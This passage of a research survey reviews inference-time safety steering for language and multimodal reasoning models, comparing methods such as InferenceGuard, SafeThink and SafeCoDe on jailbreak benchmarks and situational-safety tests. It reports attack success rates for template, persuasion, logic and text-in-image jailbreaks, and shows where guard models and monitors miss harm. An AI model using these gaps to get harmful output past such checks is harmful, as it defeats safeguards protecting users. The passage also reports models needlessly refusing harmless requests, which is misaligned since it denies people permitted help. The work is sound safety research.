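| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At α = 5%, the filter made no measurable difference to safety on HH-RLHF or on BeaverTails, where 86.5% of answers were harmless with it and 86% without. It still changed about 17% of the HH-RLHF answers. At most about 4 percentage points of that were safe answers, so the filter must have changed most of the roughly 16% that were unsafe, yet about as many answers were unsafe afterward. The scorer apparently flagged most of the unsafe answers, but at such a low threshold the filter accepts replacement tokens that are still likely to lead to harmful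 text.

The share of helpful answers fell by only 8 points between the weakest and strongest settings, so a changed answer is not necessarily worse. Some of that fall was intended, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a moral refusal as unhelpful. Einbinder and colleagues advise against α = 85%. At that setting on HH-RLHF, 68% of answers reached a point where none of the 40 candidates passed.

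Across the strengths tested for each method, the filter stayed closest to the base model's answers for a given level of safety. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods, and sometimes better, but it had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimated values, up to twice the scores' usual variation within an answer. The filter produced a larger share of harmless answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three datasets and five noise levels, including zero. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, a weak setting that can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most exp(0.2), or about 1.22. They chose this setting to match the filter's threshold as closely as they could, but a larger λ might have narrowed the gap. Noise also pushes some estimates below the threshold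 at random, so the filter intervenes more often, a drawback that the share of harmless answers does not measure.

Their theory gives a more mixed picture of robustness. If every estimated value is within η of the true one, errors can move at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability between tokens under reweighting, or about 24% for λ = 5 and η = 0.1. Errors affect the filter only when they push a token across the threshold c. In the example of a harmful request with c = 0.5, no token has a value within 0.1 of the threshold, so errors of that size change nothing. With c = 0.3, an error that raises the value of hedging from 0.20 to 0.30 lets it pass, and its probability jumps from 0 to 67%. A filter can be much more robust than reweighting or much more fragile, depending on how many tokens have values near c.

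The safety labels are another weakness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the scorer's training data and judged the final answers, so the scorer may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%). The judge was also instructed to mark any answer containing an explicit slur as unsafe, even if the answer quoted the slur only to condemn it.

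Filtering can also make a particular answer worse. In three of the six examples that Einbinder and colleagues published, the base model's answer was safe and the filtered one was not. In one, both answers began by discouraging the use of an incendiary weapon, but only the filtered one went on to describe it. They picked these examples as illustrations, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens. All the tests used text alone, although a scorer that reads hidden states could in principle detect danger in an image with suitable training data.

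### Bounding the harm that gets through

Calibration can also bound the opposite error, in which unsafe text reaches the user. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a decoder that writes one claim at a time, where a claim usually ends at a full stop or a new line. After each claim, a guard model scores its confidence that the text so far is safe. If the score is too low, the decoder deletes the claim and writes another. If repeated attempts fail, it adds noise to the base model's stored internal state so that the next attempts vary more.

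The risk of an answer is 1 minus the guard's probability that it is safe. Kang and colleagues bound the average risk by running the decoder on calibration prompts, averaging the risk of the answers, and calculating an upper limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence. If the average is 2% over 1,000 prompts, the limit at 95% confidence is just over 3%. With the same average over 100 prompts, it is about 7%. The limit applies to the average, so a single answer can still be much riskier, and it doesn't account for harm that the guard fails to recognise.

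They also prove that their decoder samples from the base model's safe answers in their original proportions, assuming that one unsafe claim makes the whole answer unsafe. A small example contradicts this result. Suppose the base model chooses equally between two safe openings. It always continues the first safely, but continues the second safely only 10% of the time. Then 91% of its safe answers begin with the first opening. The claim-by-claim decoder accepts both openings and rewrites only the second claim if it is unsafe, so it still uses each opening half the time. To recover the original proportions, it would have to restart the whole answer whenever a claim failed, which would take far more computation.

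### Setting the price of harm from a budget

Developers often want to steer for helpfulness as well as safety. They then have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm. LARA, the method that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduced in July 2026, calculates this price from a safety budget. It scores each answer as

reward − price × cost

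The reward model measures helpfulness and the cost model measures harm. The developer sets a limit on the average harm score, and LARA looks for the smallest penalty on harm that keeps the average within that limit.

For complete responses, a simple binary search can find the right penalty weight, because the average cost never rises as the weight increases. Under the steering formula, a small increase in the weight lowers the average cost at a rate of λ times the variance of the cost among steered answers to the same prompt, and a variance is never negative. The researchers calibrated the weight on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights as a cautious estimate.

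The table shows the prices for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20. The cost model gives safe answers negative costs, so a lower budget is stricter.

| Budget for the average cost | Price | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None is high enough | – |

The first budget requires no weight on the safety score, because selecting for helpfulness alone already satisfies it. The required weight then rises steeply as safer answers become harder to find among the base model's samples. No weight can meet a budget of −5, because best-of-20 can only choose from what the base model writes.

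An average can also hide serious failures. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −4, which meets a budget of −4 even though one answer in ten is clearly harmful.

The researchers used LARA's score in several decoders and tested them on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. As measured by separate reward and cost models, best-of-20 with the calibrated safety weight balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the decoding methods, though a model trained with Safe RLHF did better still. CD-Q, the controlled-decoding method with a trained value function, was the most harmless of the token-by-token methods. ARGS did poorly on helpfulness, as did PARGS, the fragment-trained method of Rashid and colleagues. In this evaluation, all three token-by-token methods were less helpful than the unsteered model.

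This ordering supports training a scorer to predict the value of unfinished text, as CD-Q does. It is weaker evidence about how well token-by-token steering could work, because the token-by-token decoders all used a fixed weight of 2 on the score, and LARA's price is only a heuristic for them. The researchers also had to write their own version of CD-Q because no public code was available.

GPT-4o-mini, a second judge, gave a broadly similar ranking, but its ratings for best-of-20 barely changed with the penalty weight. The researchers point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. A judge that mostly rates overall quality would miss a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, so this result does not refute LARA. But the evidence for the calibrated penalty weight still rests on models from the same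 project as the BeaverTails data, and those models may share some of the steering models' errors.

### A budget for every answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety budget to each answer instead of to the average. Its method, InferenceGuard, starts every answer with a budget of 10 and subtracts the safety cost of each new piece of text. An answer that uses up its budget receives a very large penalty. While some budget remains, the decoder prefers the most helpful continuation. This avoids a fault that Ji and colleagues observed in methods that give safety cost a fixed weight, which were "too safe on already safe answers".

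A remaining budget is little use to a decoder that chooses one token at a time, because it has no effect until it runs out, and by then the decoder cannot undo what it has written. InferenceGuard therefore compares 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and repeats. A critic network with about 0.7 billion parameters uses the base model's internal states and the remaining budget to predict whether the answer will finish within budget. If no continuation looks safe, the decoder tries again and bans, at each position, the tokens that the failed attempts had there.

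The table shows results on PKU-SafeRLHF for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training. The fixed-penalty methods subtract five times the cost from the reward. The average cost is evidently on a different scale from the total that counts against the budget of 10, since an average of 1.33 would otherwise be well within it.

| Method | Answers within budget | Average cost | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
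|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.47% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-500, fixed price | 52.17% | −1.27 | 6.04 | 145 |
| Best-of-500, budget per answer | 65.74% | 0.42 | 7.78 | 145 |
| Block search, fixed price | 52.43% | −1.28 | 6.69 | 60 |
| Block search, budget per answer | 61.79% | 0.55 | 8.69 | 82 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |

With both best-of-500 and block search, a fixed penalty gave a lower average harm score, but a limit on each answer's score kept more answers within that limit and earned a higher reward. Much of the fixed penalty's effect was to make safe answers even safer. InferenceGuard kept far more answers within the limit than the other methods in the table, but it took about 65 times as long as ordinary decoding. On Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training, the share of answers within the limit rose from 75.89% to 100%,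 and the time per answer rose from 1.2 to 39 seconds.

Ji and colleagues prove that the best decoder for their objective is "almost surely" safe, meaning that it has zero probability of exceeding the budget, provided its average cost is finite. The objective assigns an infinite cost to exceeding the budget, so any nonzero chance of doing so would make the average cost infinite.

The theorem therefore assumes that some decoder can always stay within budget, and it applies only to the ideal decoder. InferenceGuard replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, tries a limited number of continuations and relies on a critic that makes mistakes, so nearly 9% of Alpaca-7B's answers still exceeded the budget.

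The argument also requires that costs are never negative, so that no part of an answer can increase the remaining budget. Ji and colleagues call this a natural assumption, but their cost model gives negative scores to safe text, as the averages in the table show. Unless the tracker treats these scores as zero, safe text can add to the budget. For example, a disclaimer that scores −5 would raise the budget from 10 to 15, and the answer could then include harmful text with a cost of 12 without exceeding it.

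The guarantee's main limit is that, like the bound for Immune, it covers only harm the scorer detects. The experiments could not reveal the cost model's errors because the same model steered the decoder and graded its answers. Ji and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks and leave open whether the guarantee would hold against them.

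## Does steering still work when the model reasons before it answers?

Steering can still work on models that reason before answering, but picking the safest of the model's own samples may not be enough. The main evidence comes from SafeThink, which checks each reasoning step with a guard model and inserts a short safety reminder when a step looks dangerous. It made attacks succeed much less often on six multimodal reasoning models. Its developers did not measure how often it makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

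### What reasoning training does to safety

A multimodal reasoning model takes an image and a request, writes reasoning steps, and then answers. Developers usually start from an ordinary multimodal model and fine-tune it on worked examples, use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, or do both. This training improves performance on tasks such as mathematics, but it can undo earlier safety training.

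The loss can be large. On the Hades benchmark, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% of the time on R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL. Hades pairs harmful instructions about violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse with related images. An image may be generated, have the instruction written on it, or be altered to make a harmful response more likely.

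*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 multimodal reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that most had become less safe. The loss was large on jailbreak benchmarks and smaller on tests of whether a model notices a risk in the user's input. *Safety Tax* (2025) found a similar loss in text models. Further safety training reversed the loss but made the models worse at reasoning.

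Comparisons between released models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models often differ in training data too. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* by testing Qwen3, a text model whose reasoning users can switch on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, but only by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. For the largest model, the share rose from 18.3% to 20.0%.

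Forcing R1-Onevision to skip its reasoning lowered attack success only from 69.07% to 62.04%. Writing out the reasoning therefore probably explains only a small part of the 50-point gap on Hades. Most of the gap likely comes from how the extra training changed the weights.

Steering could still recover the lost safety if the training hid safe behaviour without erasing it. Li et al. concluded in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that the original safety mechanisms remain in reasoning models. They restored much of the safety of four such models by training small add-on weights in a few layers. *Mitigating Safety Context Amnesia in Multimodal Reasoning Models via Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning* describes a related failure with images. When a harmful aim is embedded in an innocent-looking context, models correctly recognise the danger in the image but stop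 acting on it to keep their reasoning consistent with that context.

### When safe steps are too rare to sample

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N samples, needs at least one safe sample. If a safe next step has probability p, the chance that N samples include one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.001 and N = 20, this is about 2%. Raising it to 50% would take 693 samples. Reweighting a shortlist of tokens, as Immune does, has a similar limit.

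*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* introduced SafeThink in February 2026 and tested steering during reasoning on Hades with three models, R1-Onevision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. Partway through the reasoning, the decoder sampled up to 20 next steps and kept the one with the highest safety score. Even with 20 samples, that score stayed below the safety threshold. With a safety reminder in the context, two samples were enough to exceed it.

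The SafeThink paper concludes that safe continuations had almost no probability without the reminder. That cannot be true of every prompt, because in the main Hades test VLAA-Thinker gave three safe responses out of three to 71% of prompts with no defence. The sampling experiment may have used harder prompts, or the guard may give low scores to early steps that merely restate a harmful request, even when the model would go on to refuse. If the guard does this, choosing among 20 finished responses might work much better than choosing among 20 steps.

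A lack of safe samples also hinders training. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* found that rewarding safe reasoning was not enough on its own, partly because the model's sampled attempts were too similar. Inserting corrections into unsafe reasoning reliably made it safer.

### How SafeThink works

SafeThink, which its developers presented at the ICML conference in 2026, aims for reasoning that is safe enough instead of as safe as possible. Its target is that the next step should score at least c with at least some chosen probability ρ:

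P(safety score of next step ≥ c) ≥ ρ

The decoder works as follows:

1. The base model writes a candidate reasoning step.
2. A guard model scores the reasoning so far, including the new step, on a scale from −1 to 1. The main experiments used Llama Guard 3.
3. If the score is at least c = 0, the decoder keeps the step.
4. If the score is lower, the decoder discards the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again. The experiments used three new candidates.
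5. The process continues until the reasoning ends and the model writes its answer.

The score determines when to intervene but does not reweight any tokens. The reminder changes their probabilities by changing the text the model continues from. This matters when safe steps are rare. For three samples to include at least one safe step 95% of the time, the reminder has to raise the probability of a safe step to about 0.63.

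To find a reminder, the team drew 500 random examples from the study's four benchmarks, showed GPT-4 unsafe reasoning from them, and asked for corrections of one to five tokens. It then measured how well each correction produced safe next steps and how much it shifted the model's probabilities (KL divergence).

Phrases about safety raised the safety score above the threshold, but phrases only about thinking more, such as "Wait, think again", did not. "Wait, think safely" gave the highest safety score with a low KL divergence, so the team used it in every experiment.

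The printed selection rule differs from this procedure. It picks the phrase with the lowest KL divergence among those whose estimated probability of a safe step is at least c. Since c is 0, every phrase passes, and the rule would favour one that changes nothing. The threshold was presumably meant to be ρ.

The team chose the threshold c = 0 based on tests on JailBreakV-28K, the large set of jailbreaks used to test Immune. They generated 20 responses to each of 500 prompts, grouped the responses by guard score, and had GPT-4 judge their safety. The share of safe responses rose steeply up to a score of 0, then levelled off at about 90%. A higher threshold would therefore add little safety, but about one in ten responses above the threshold was still unsafe.

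### Results on six models

The team tested SafeThink on four benchmarks: JailBreakV-28K, Hades, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4 judged both the reasoning and the answer. The model responded to each attack three times, and the attack counted as successful if any response contained harmful content.

This measure is strict, so an attack success rate of 69.07% means that between 32% and 69% of individual responses were harmful. The share is 32% if every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful response, and 69% if the responses to each prompt are either all harmful or all safe.

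The table shows attack success rates on Hades. "No reasoning" forces the model to leave its reasoning empty. "Safety opening" is a method called SafePath, which starts every chain of reasoning with a fixed sentence about safety. AdaShield, an alternative to Immune, adds a warning to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | No reasoning | Safety opening | AdaShield | SafeThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
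| R1-Onevision | 69.07% | 62.04% | 50.18% | 43.78% | 5.65% |
| LlamaV-o1 | 66.80% | 61.38% | 35.82% | 31.51% | 6.00% |
| OpenVLThinker | 66.67% | 47.02% | 29.16% | 21.07% | 2.18% |
| Vision-R1 | 61.96% | 60.98% | 55.87% | 21.87% | 8.35% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 28.67% | 25.51% | 23.60% | 12.89% | 2.22% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 26.85% | 27.11% | 10.71% | 10.93% | 2.04% |

SafeThink and the safety opening both add a few words about safety to the reasoning, but SafeThink did far better on every model. This is probably because it responds to an actual unsafe step, discards that step, and can repeat the reminder.

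On JailBreakV-28K, SafeThink reduced the attack success rate against LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74%. These averages weight template, persuasion and logic attacks equally, although templates make up most of the benchmark. Logic attacks, which disguise the request, succeeded most often against the undefended model, at 77% to 85% depending on the picture. SafeThink reduced that range to 3% to 7%.

The weakest result was for LlamaV-o1 on FigStep, which puts harmful instructions into images as text. Attack success fell from 60.20% to 17.20%, but the final average is low partly because it includes adult content, financial advice and legal opinion, where attacks rarely succeeded even without steering. In the other seven categories, the rate fell from 81% to 24% and stayed highest for hate speech and malware.

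Replacing Llama Guard 3 with Qwen3Guard gave similar results. LlamaV-o1's rate on JailBreakV-28K fell to 4.82%, and R1-Onevision's rate on Hades fell to 5.1%. SafeThink therefore does not depend on one particular guard model, although the two guards may miss some of the same unsafe content.

The team chose SafeThink's reminder using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks used to test it, which gives SafeThink some advantage. The advantage is probably small on these benchmarks, because the team chose only one short phrase and kept the examples separate from the test data. It is harder to predict how well the reminder would work against other kinds of attacks.

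SafeThink barely affected accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. Accuracy fell from 65.20% to 65.00% in the headline result, and from 63.51% to 63.46% on average over five models. However, mathematics questions seldom look dangerous, so they should rarely trigger the guard. Raising the threshold to 0.3 did cause needless interventions, and R1-Onevision's accuracy fell to 61.4%.

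### Why the first steps matter most

SafeThink also tests limiting the reminder to the first m reasoning steps, using LlamaV-o1 on JailBreakV-28K, R1-Onevision on Hades and OpenVLThinker on FigStep. In all three cases, steering just the first one to three steps sharply reduced attack success, and steering more steps added little.

A likely explanation is that the early steps set the plan for the rest. A model tends to refuse a harmful request if it starts by noting the danger, and to continue if it starts by working out how to fulfil the request. Steering always began at the first step in this experiment, so the results show that early steering is usually enough, but not that later steering would fail.

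Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, provide independent evidence from four text-only reasoning models. They generated eight chains of reasoning for each prompt, cut each one off at several points, and sampled eight final answers from each point. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the average of

4 · q · (1 − q)

measures how undecided the outcome still is. It is 0 if every answer has the same outcome and 1 if refusals and compliant answers are equally common. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, about the level of a 95-to-5 split.

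The outcome was often predictable even earlier, from the hidden state at the first reasoning token. Given one harmful prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, a linear probe on this hidden state ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of reasoning appeared to switch between refusing and complying, and 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer.

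Early steering should also disturb the model less. The SafeThink team bounds the total KL divergence from the base model by adding up the divergences at the m steered steps:

KL(steered ‖ base) ≤ sum over steps t = 1 to m of KL(step t with reminder ‖ step t without it)

The bound treats every step after m as unsteered. In the team's published examples, however, the reminder stays in the reasoning, so the model still reads it when writing later steps. The bound leaves out this lasting effect, which may largely explain why a few reminders are enough.

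### Do reminders only make the model refuse more?

A safety reminder can lower attack success by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert safety text into reasoning and found that they mostly reduced one error, either answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, while increasing the other. SafeRemind, the one most similar to SafeThink, inserts reminders during the reasoning when the model's uncertainty suggests that it is about to decide. The table shows the rates without and with SafeRemind.

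| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% |

On Phi-4-Reasoning, SafeRemind raised the rate of wrongly refused requests by more than twice as many percentage points as it lowered the rate of harmful answers. SafeThink may avoid much of this increase in wrong refusals, because it inserts a reminder only when the guard detects danger in the reasoning. That depends on how often the guard wrongly flags the reasoning on harmless questions about weapons, drugs or crime. The MathVista results don't measure this, and Ri and colleagues did not test SafeThink.

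SafeThink also checks the reasoning but not the answer that follows it. Yousaf and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SafeThink, found that safe reasoning does not always lead to a safe answer. They fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT on examples it had generated under safety guidance. When the guidance covered only the reasoning, the average attack success rate on FigStep and a small version of JailBreakV-28K fell from 58.1% to 29.9%. When it also covered the final answer, the rate fell to 1.7%. These were training experiments, so they do not show how often SafeThink lets an unsafe answer through. Still, scoring the answer as well would be a simple precaution.

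*SFCoT* (2026) responds differently to a dangerous step. It combines scores for the step's wording, meaning and compliance with a safety policy, and ends the reasoning if the step is clearly unsafe. For a borderline step, it writes several versions with the same meaning and checks how much their scores vary, since a large variation suggests that the original score was unreliable. A false alarm that ends the reasoning leaves the user without an answer, whereas after a false alarm in SafeThink the model can still go on to help.

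## Which harms does steering miss in multimodal models?

Steering misses most cases in which the picture makes an otherwise harmless question dangerous. In an independent test of Immune on such questions, the steered models still mishandled 84% to 98% of the dangerous scenes. SafeCoDe, a decoder designed for this problem, mishandled 63% to 86%. There is little or no evidence on how well steering works for long conversations, sound, video or the actions of AI agents, or against attackers who adapt to it.

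### One question, two scenes

Most of the attacks described so far contain something harmful in the text or the picture, but harmless text and a harmless picture can also be dangerous together. *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of a disinfectant and a toilet cleaner, with a request to calculate how much of each to use. Mixing the two products releases toxic chlorine gas.

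*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MSSBench, a benchmark for this kind of danger. It has 1,960 pairs of a picture and a request, half safe and half dangerous. In one example, a user asks how to practise running. The model should help if the picture shows a clean walkway, but point out the danger if it shows the edge of a cliff. The user means no harm in either case, so a safety model has no malicious intent to detect.

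The benchmark has 1,200 chat questions and 760 instructions for a household robot. For the chat questions, Zhou and colleagues started from ordinary photographs. For each photograph, GPT-4o proposed an activity that would be safe in that setting and a place where it would be dangerous, such as swinging a baseball bat on a field and inside a shop. The team then searched the web for pictures of the dangerous places, and three researchers checked the results. Each original photograph and its dangerous counterpart come with the same question.

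A model that always helps averages 50%, because it gets every safe scene right and every dangerous one wrong. Several models did little better in 2024. LLaVA-1.6 handled 99.1% of safe chat scenes correctly but only 1.7% of dangerous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models tested, scored 94.8% and 43.5%, respectively.

Even these low scores can overstate how much a model uses the picture. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced every picture with a blank one. Qwen3-VL-32B still scored 95.35% on the "safe" chat scenes and 13.36% on the "dangerous" ones, almost the same as with the real pictures. A model can therefore average 54% on this benchmark without seeing the pictures. With blank pictures the two halves are identical, so the two scores would add up to about 100% if the scoring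 rules were exact opposites. They add up to nearly 109%, presumably because some answers, such as help with a general caution, count as correct in both halves.

Lou and colleagues found that the automatic judge also marked some helpful answers to safe scenes as wrong because they mentioned a risk, for example by advising care with a heavy-duty drill. They replaced the judge with three human annotators.

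### Harmless requests that look risky

A model could do well on dangerous scenes by warning about everything, so a fair test also needs harmless requests that look risky. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collects 300 of these. In one, the picture shows a girl holding a parrot, and the user asks if putting it in a cage is safe. Some models refused because they took "it" to mean the girl. Other pictures contain something that only looks threatening, such as a dinosaur sculpture, or show violence to condemn it, as in a poster against domestic abuse.

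The benchmark measures the share of requests that a model refuses, and general advice that avoids the question counts as a refusal. A rate of zero is not necessarily ideal, because for 9% of the requests, most of the five human reviewers thought an AI could not answer without giving harmful content.

Refusal rates for harmless requests in 2024 ranged from under 1% for mPLUG-Owl2 to 76.33% for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in a companion set also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

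Li and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro to study why 30 requests had triggered refusals. When a harmless object looked threatening, adding an accurate written description of the picture often stopped the refusal. For the other two kinds of request, the models usually still refused, even when the prompt also explained what the user meant. A safety scorer that correctly identifies what a picture shows could therefore still push a model towards needless refusals.

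### Immune on both tests

Immune's own evaluation did not measure needless refusals. Liu and colleagues ran Immune on four open models with both MSSBench and MOSSBench, and the table also includes their own method, SafeCoDe. "Dangerous scenes" gives the share of dangerous chat scenes in MSSBench that the model handled correctly, and "harmless refused" gives the refusal rate on MOSSBench.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Immune | SafeCoDe |
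|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Dangerous scenes | 2.50% | 2.17% | 30.10% |
| | Harmless refused | 7.33% | 10.67% | 6.00% |
| Idefics-9B | Dangerous scenes | 5.50% | 3.51% | 31.61% |
| | Harmless refused | 18.33% | 30.00% | 8.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Dangerous scenes | 7.33% | 4.53% | 13.57% |
| | Harmless refused | 5.02% | 6.33% | 3.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Dangerous scenes | 12.77% | 15.89% | 36.96% |
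| | Harmless refused | 23.67% | 7.67% | 6.33% |

Immune stopped most of the known jailbreaks in its own tests, but it barely changed how models handled dangerous scenes. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the change from 2.50% to 2.17% is about two scenes out of 600. Three of the four models handled dangerous scenes slightly worse and refused harmless requests more often, while Qwen3-VL-32B improved on both measures.

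The formula Liu and colleagues give for Immune includes the picture among the scorer's inputs, so the cause may not be a text-only scorer, which could not have distinguished the two scenes in a pair. Another possible cause is that ordinary answers open with harmless words. Even at the edge of a cliff, "To improve your running, start with" contains nothing to penalise unless the scorer predicts that the rest of the answer will lack a warning. A third possibility is that the base model rarely puts the start of a warning on the shortlist.

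The comparison warrants caution, partly because it comes from a team with a competing method. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the reward model, asking it to rate unfinished responses during decoding. A steering strength chosen for a trained reward model could be far too weak for GPT-4o's ratings.

They also describe Immune in two incompatible ways. In the main text, Immune "retrieves safety exemplars from a lightweight memory", while the appendix gives the steering formula with a safety reward model. Only the appendix matches the method that Ghosal and colleagues published, so the experiments tested a different method if they used a memory of examples.

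Immune and a defence that paraphrases the user's request have identical MOSSBench results on Qwen3-VL-32B, with refusal rates of 5%, 15% and 3% for the three kinds of request. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence, so the large drop in needless refusals on this model, from 23.67% to 7.67%, deserves little weight. The failure on dangerous scenes is more credible because it appears on all four models and does not depend on the duplicated figures.

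### A decoder that compares pictures

SafeCoDe tries to make the picture count in two ways, by comparing it with a noisy copy and by asking another model whether the situation is safe. It works as follows:

1. The decoder adds random noise to the picture, which hides recognisable objects but keeps some of the colours and textures.
2. It runs the base model with the real picture and with the noisy one, and subtracts 0.3 times each token's noisy-picture score from its real-picture score.
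3. GPT-4o describes the picture, and a judge model, also GPT-4o in the main tests, uses the description, the picture and the request to decide whether the situation is safe or unsafe.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe", the decoder adds 1 to the scores of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as those in "I'm sorry". If the verdict is "safe", it subtracts 1.
5. The decoder makes these changes for the first five tokens, or the first two with Idefics, and then lets the model continue normally.

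The scores here are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to a refusal token's logit multiplies its odds by e, about 2.72. Step 4 is the steering formula with λ = 1 and a very coarse score V, which is 1 or −1 for refusal tokens, depending on the verdict, and 0 for all others.

One published example shows the size of the two effects. The picture is of a properly stored pill bottle, and the answer so far is "I am". With the real picture, the next token has a 5% probability of being "sorry" and a 21% probability of being "sure", so the ratio of "sorry" to "sure" is 0.24. With the noisy picture, the probabilities are 14% and 11%. Step 2 lowers the ratio only slightly, to about 0.22, and a "safe" verdict then lowers it to 0.08.

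In the full tests, the comparison with the noisy picture mattered more than this example suggests. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the comparison alone raised the rate of correctly handled dangerous chat scenes from 2.50% to 19.21%, and the verdict alone raised it to 32.44%. On Idefics-9B, each alone reached about 18%, and the two together reached 31.61%. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the comparison alone reached 37.29%, slightly more than the full method. The Qwen figure is less certain because another table in the paper lists the full method's results as those of the comparison alone.

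SafeCoDe was clearly better than Immune on both benchmarks, and its refusal rates on MOSSBench were lower than those of the unsteered models. But it still mishandled most dangerous chat scenes on every model, partly because its judge sometimes misclassifies the situation. GPT-4o classified 73.23% of the MSSBench situations correctly, while a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, classified 58.20% correctly. Qwen3-VL-32B handled 36.96% of dangerous chat scenes correctly with GPT-4o as the judge, but only 19.57% with the smaller judge.

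Even when the judge is right, steering makes refusal only modestly more likely. If a refusal token has a probability of 10%, multiplying its odds by 2.72 raises it to about 23%. In their parameter study, Liu and colleagues varied the number of steered tokens, the weight on the noisy picture and the amount of noise, but not this multiplier. A larger multiplier might catch more dangerous scenes but also cause more needless refusals when the judge is wrong.

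A defensive prompt can make a model better at handling dangerous scenes but much worse at handling harmless requests. The Defensive Prompt Patch, a short text added to every request, raised correct handling of dangerous chat scenes on Qwen3-VL-32B to 55.43%, well above SafeCoDe's 36.96%. But the model then refused 37.33% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, and its score on safe chat scenes fell from 95.25% to 70.95%.

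Rewriting unsafe answers after the model had finished them came closer to matching SafeCoDe. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the picture, the request and the answer, and told it to rewrite anything unsafe. This raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's overall MSSBench score, which includes the household scenes, from 50.76% to 66.10%, while SafeCoDe raised it to 74.08%.

SafeCoDe also steers towards refusals, which are often not the most useful response. For example, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" doesn't warn someone standing near a cliff about the danger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce short, stock refusals and does not try to make them informative.

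The same approach gave some protection when the danger depended on two pictures together. On the "hard" part of MIS, a multi-image benchmark, SafeCoDe lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-32B from 87.90% to 59.20%, so more than half of the attacks still worked.

### Recognising danger without mentioning it

Some models distinguish more dangerous scenes from less dangerous ones but do not use this information in their answers. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tested 14 open models with up to 9.7 billion parameters. The study asked each model to label a situation "safe" or "unsafe" and recorded the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe".

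In one pair, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One picture shows a rail yard from above, and the other shows that the user is standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B put the probability of "unsafe" at 8.5% for the rail yard and 26.9% for the track. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both as safe, because neither figure reached 50%. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave 1.8% and 70.4%, so both of its labels were right. When the user asked the question directly, both models explained shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track.

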